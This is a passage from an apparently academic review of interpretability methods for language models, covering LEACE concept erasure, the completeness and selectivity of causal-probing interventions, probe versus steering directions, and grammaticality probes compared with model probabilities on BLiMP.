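Removing 12 tags doesn't require deleting 240 directions. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean vector. For a convex error such as cross-entropy, a linear classifier's average error on a class is at least its error at the class's mean, so if all the means coincide, the classifier can do no better than a constant answer.

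An eraser therefore only has to make the means equal, and LEACE does so with the smallest average squared change to the vectors. For two classes with mean difference $\Delta$, and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all the vectors together, the formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w \cdot \Delta}\,\Delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean. The method measures the feature along $w$ but changes the vector along $\Delta$. In the altered animal example, with *dog* at (5, 4), *dogs* at (7, 4), *cat* at (2, 1) and *cats* at (4, 1), $\Delta$ is (2, 0) and $w$ points along (1, −1). LEACE moves *dog* and *dogs* to (6, 4) and *cat* and *cats* to (3, 1). Number has gone, whereas deleting the probe's direction at right angles left *dog* and *dogs* apart.

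*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE rescales the vectors to have equal variance in every direction, then removes at most one direction when there are two classes. It removes at most 11 directions when there are 12 tags.

LEACE's guarantee covers only the average error of linear classifiers. Suppose a coordinate is −1, −1 and 2 for three singular words and 0 for three plural ones. Both means are 0, so LEACE would leave the coordinate alone, but a non-linear layer could still separate zero from non-zero. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that even a linear score can still carry information about the feature when researchers measure it by AUC. In this example, a plural word scores higher than a singular one in two thirds of pairs. Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer in turn, which they call concept scrubbing, to stop later layers from rebuilding a feature linearly.

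### How complete and selective the interventions are

An experiment that changes a model's vectors can leave some of the targeted feature behind or damage something else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both problems with *validation probes*, which they train separately from the probes that guide the intervention. They test BERT's choice of verb in sentences like *the boy with the keys locks the door*. The intervention targets the grammatical number of the subject, *boy*, and should leave the number of *keys* unchanged. They trained the validation probes on sentences in which the two numbers were independent, so that a probe for one would not rely on the other.

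*Completeness* measures how close the validation probe's output comes to the intended one. If an intervention is meant to turn singular into plural and the probe then gives plural a probability of 0.7, completeness is 0.7. If the intervention is meant to erase number, the intended output is 0.5 for each value. A probability of 0.7 misses by 0.2 out of a possible 0.5, so completeness is 0.6. *Selectivity*, which Hewitt and Liang define differently, is 1 minus the change in the validation probe's output for the other feature, as a share of the largest possible change. If the probability that *keys* is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6, selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. The intervention's *reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity.

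Canby and colleagues found a trade-off between completeness and selectivity. No method was reliable in every layer. Linear interventions were more reliable in later layers, and non-linear ones in early and middle layers. Methods that replace one value of a feature with another were far more reliable than two methods that erase the feature, including the one Elazar and colleagues used. The more reliable interventions also changed BERT's behaviour more.

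Part of erasure's disadvantage may come from how completeness is defined. Suppose that after erasure the validation probe gives singular a probability of 0.9 for every sentence. Its answer then carries no information about the subject, but completeness is only 0.2. Canby and colleagues defend this standard by arguing that a model with no information should favour neither value. That is reasonable for a vector that goes back into the model, because a constant "singular" would still push BERT towards singular verbs. However, low completeness does not always mean that information remains. Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE.

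*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama 3 8B and a small Pythia model. The paper's own method was the most reliable of four on nearly all the agreement tests.

### The best probe is not the best lever

Researchers often take a probe's direction and add it to a model's vectors to change the output, which they call *steering*. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the one that best changes the output. They built a family of directions from the difference between the class means, $\Delta\mu$, and the covariance within the classes, $\Sigma_W$:

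$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Suppose the class means differ by (1, 1), and the variance within each class is 9 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second. With $\lambda$ near 0, the direction is proportional to (0.11, 1), which helps tell the classes apart because it puts little weight on the noisy first coordinate. With $\lambda = 5$, the average variance, the direction is proportional to (0.43, 1), and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches the mean difference, (1, 1).

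The study covers truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The steering effect is the change in the model's preference for a true answer over the best false one for truthfulness, and the change in the odds of positive against negative words for sentiment. Stronger steering changes the model's predictions more overall, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that disturbed predictions on neutral text equally.

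The table gives the ranges of $\lambda$, in multiples of the average within-class variance $\tau$, whose results were within one standard error of the best. The last two columns give the steering effect at $\lambda = \tau$ as a share of the effect of the mean difference, first with the original texts and then with the same kind of text for both probing and steering.

| Concept | Model | Best for probing | Best for steering | Effect at $\tau$ | Effect at $\tau$, matched |
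|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 1–3 | 316 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 1 | 100–316 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3–1 | 32 | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 3 | 32 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3 | 32 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1 | 10–32 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In all six cases, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was, and the same held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best probes had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference had 0.60 to 0.89. Exactly which direction steers best is less certain. With the original texts, an intermediate direction changed sentiment 27 to 56% more than the mean difference did, but with matched texts this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

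We can explain most of the pattern by assuming that the output responds only to the part of a push along the mean difference. A direction's effect then depends on its angle to the mean difference. The curves predicted this way correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 or higher in every case. LEACE also measures along one direction and edits along another.

The directions also differed in how well they transferred to another model. Sadeghi and Becker translated them with a linear map fitted to neutral text. Translated probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the second model's own probes, and translated mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect. Some of the loss may come from the map.

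Neither concept is a grammatical feature, and the directions come from a formula rather than ordinary probe training. But the algebra does not depend on the concept. If a researcher shifts BERT's representations along a part-of-speech probe's direction and sees little change, they should therefore try the mean difference before concluding that BERT does not use part of speech.

### Grammaticality in the vectors and in the probabilities

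Even if a model's vectors separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, its sentence probabilities may not do so equally well. Two studies from 2026 compared a probe with the probabilities on the BLiMP sentence pairs and got different results.

Li and Kim measured how often their mean-difference probe scored the grammatical sentence of a pair higher, and how often the model assigned that sentence the higher probability. Across their 25 models, the probe's accuracy ranged from 13.4 percentage points below the probability's to 6.9 points above it. The probe was clearly less accurate in small models, but the gap closed as models grew, and the probe was more accurate in some of the larger ones. The difference in accuracy (probe minus probability) had a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of model size.

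*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* describes a logistic probe trained on 50,000 ordinary sentences and corrupted copies. Each copy had up to five words inserted or deleted, or a stretch of five words shuffled. In all six models, the probe predicted grammaticality better than the model's probabilities did.

| Test | Probe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, accuracy on pairs | 80–88% | 75–80% |
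| BLiMP, AUC on single sentences | 0.71–0.79 | 0.58–0.62 |
| CoLA, AUC on single sentences | 0.74–0.82 | 0.62–0.70 |

The probe's advantage over probability is larger on single sentences, where differences in word choice and meaning affect probability more than within a matched pair. The probe did worse than probability at telling plausible from implausible sentences, as a probe for grammar should. It also did worse on Dutch sentence pairs in all four models tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it scored 77%, compared with 84% for probability.

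The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Li and Kim's models start at 14 million parameters, while the other study's start at about a billion, a size at which Li and Kim's gap was already narrowing. Li and Kim used the last layer, while the other study chose each model's best layer, usually in the middle. The other study also used tens of thousands of training sentences, while Li and Kim used 1,600. The type of probe probably matters too, because a mean difference ignores the variation within classes that a trained classifier can correct for. In Sadeghi and Becker's results, that correction raised AUC by at least several points. Li and Kim attribute their lower accuracies to the simple probe and the fixed layer. Running both probes on the same layers of the same models would show how much each choice contributes.

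A model could lower a sentence's probability for every grammatical error and still give the ungrammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability because its words are more common. A probe can therefore identify grammatical sentences more accurately than the model's probabilities do without this being evidence that the model fails to use grammatical information. If the probe and the probabilities closely match, both could still follow from something else in the vectors, so the match is not evidence of use. To find out, researchers would have to remove or shift the grammaticality direction and see whether this changes which sentences the model gives higher probability.

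### Why probe first

Interventions on a model's vectors usually start from a probe. Elazar and colleagues needed probes to find the directions to remove and to know when to stop, and Canby and colleagues needed more probes to check the result. Hernandez and Andreas likewise had to find BERT's verb dimensions before they could delete them. Barez and colleagues describe the probing work of 2016 to 2019 as a rich catalogue of the information in model activations. Such a catalogue supplies candidates for causal tests and is easy to extend.

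A failed probe can also rule out a feature the model might use. Elazar and colleagues argue that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot be using the information. This is too strong for a linear probe, since later layers can use information encoded non-linearly, but it is right for a part of the model that computes only functions the probe could have learned. Ravichander and colleagues agree that negative results can be more informative than positive ones. They add that probing suits researchers who want to reuse the vectors for another task, because what the vectors contain matters there, not how the original model used it.

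However, probe accuracy is a poor guide to which layer to test. When words were masked, Elazar and colleagues could extract part of speech accurately only towards the last layers, but removing it did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. Intervening only where the probe scored highest would have missed the effect at layer 3.
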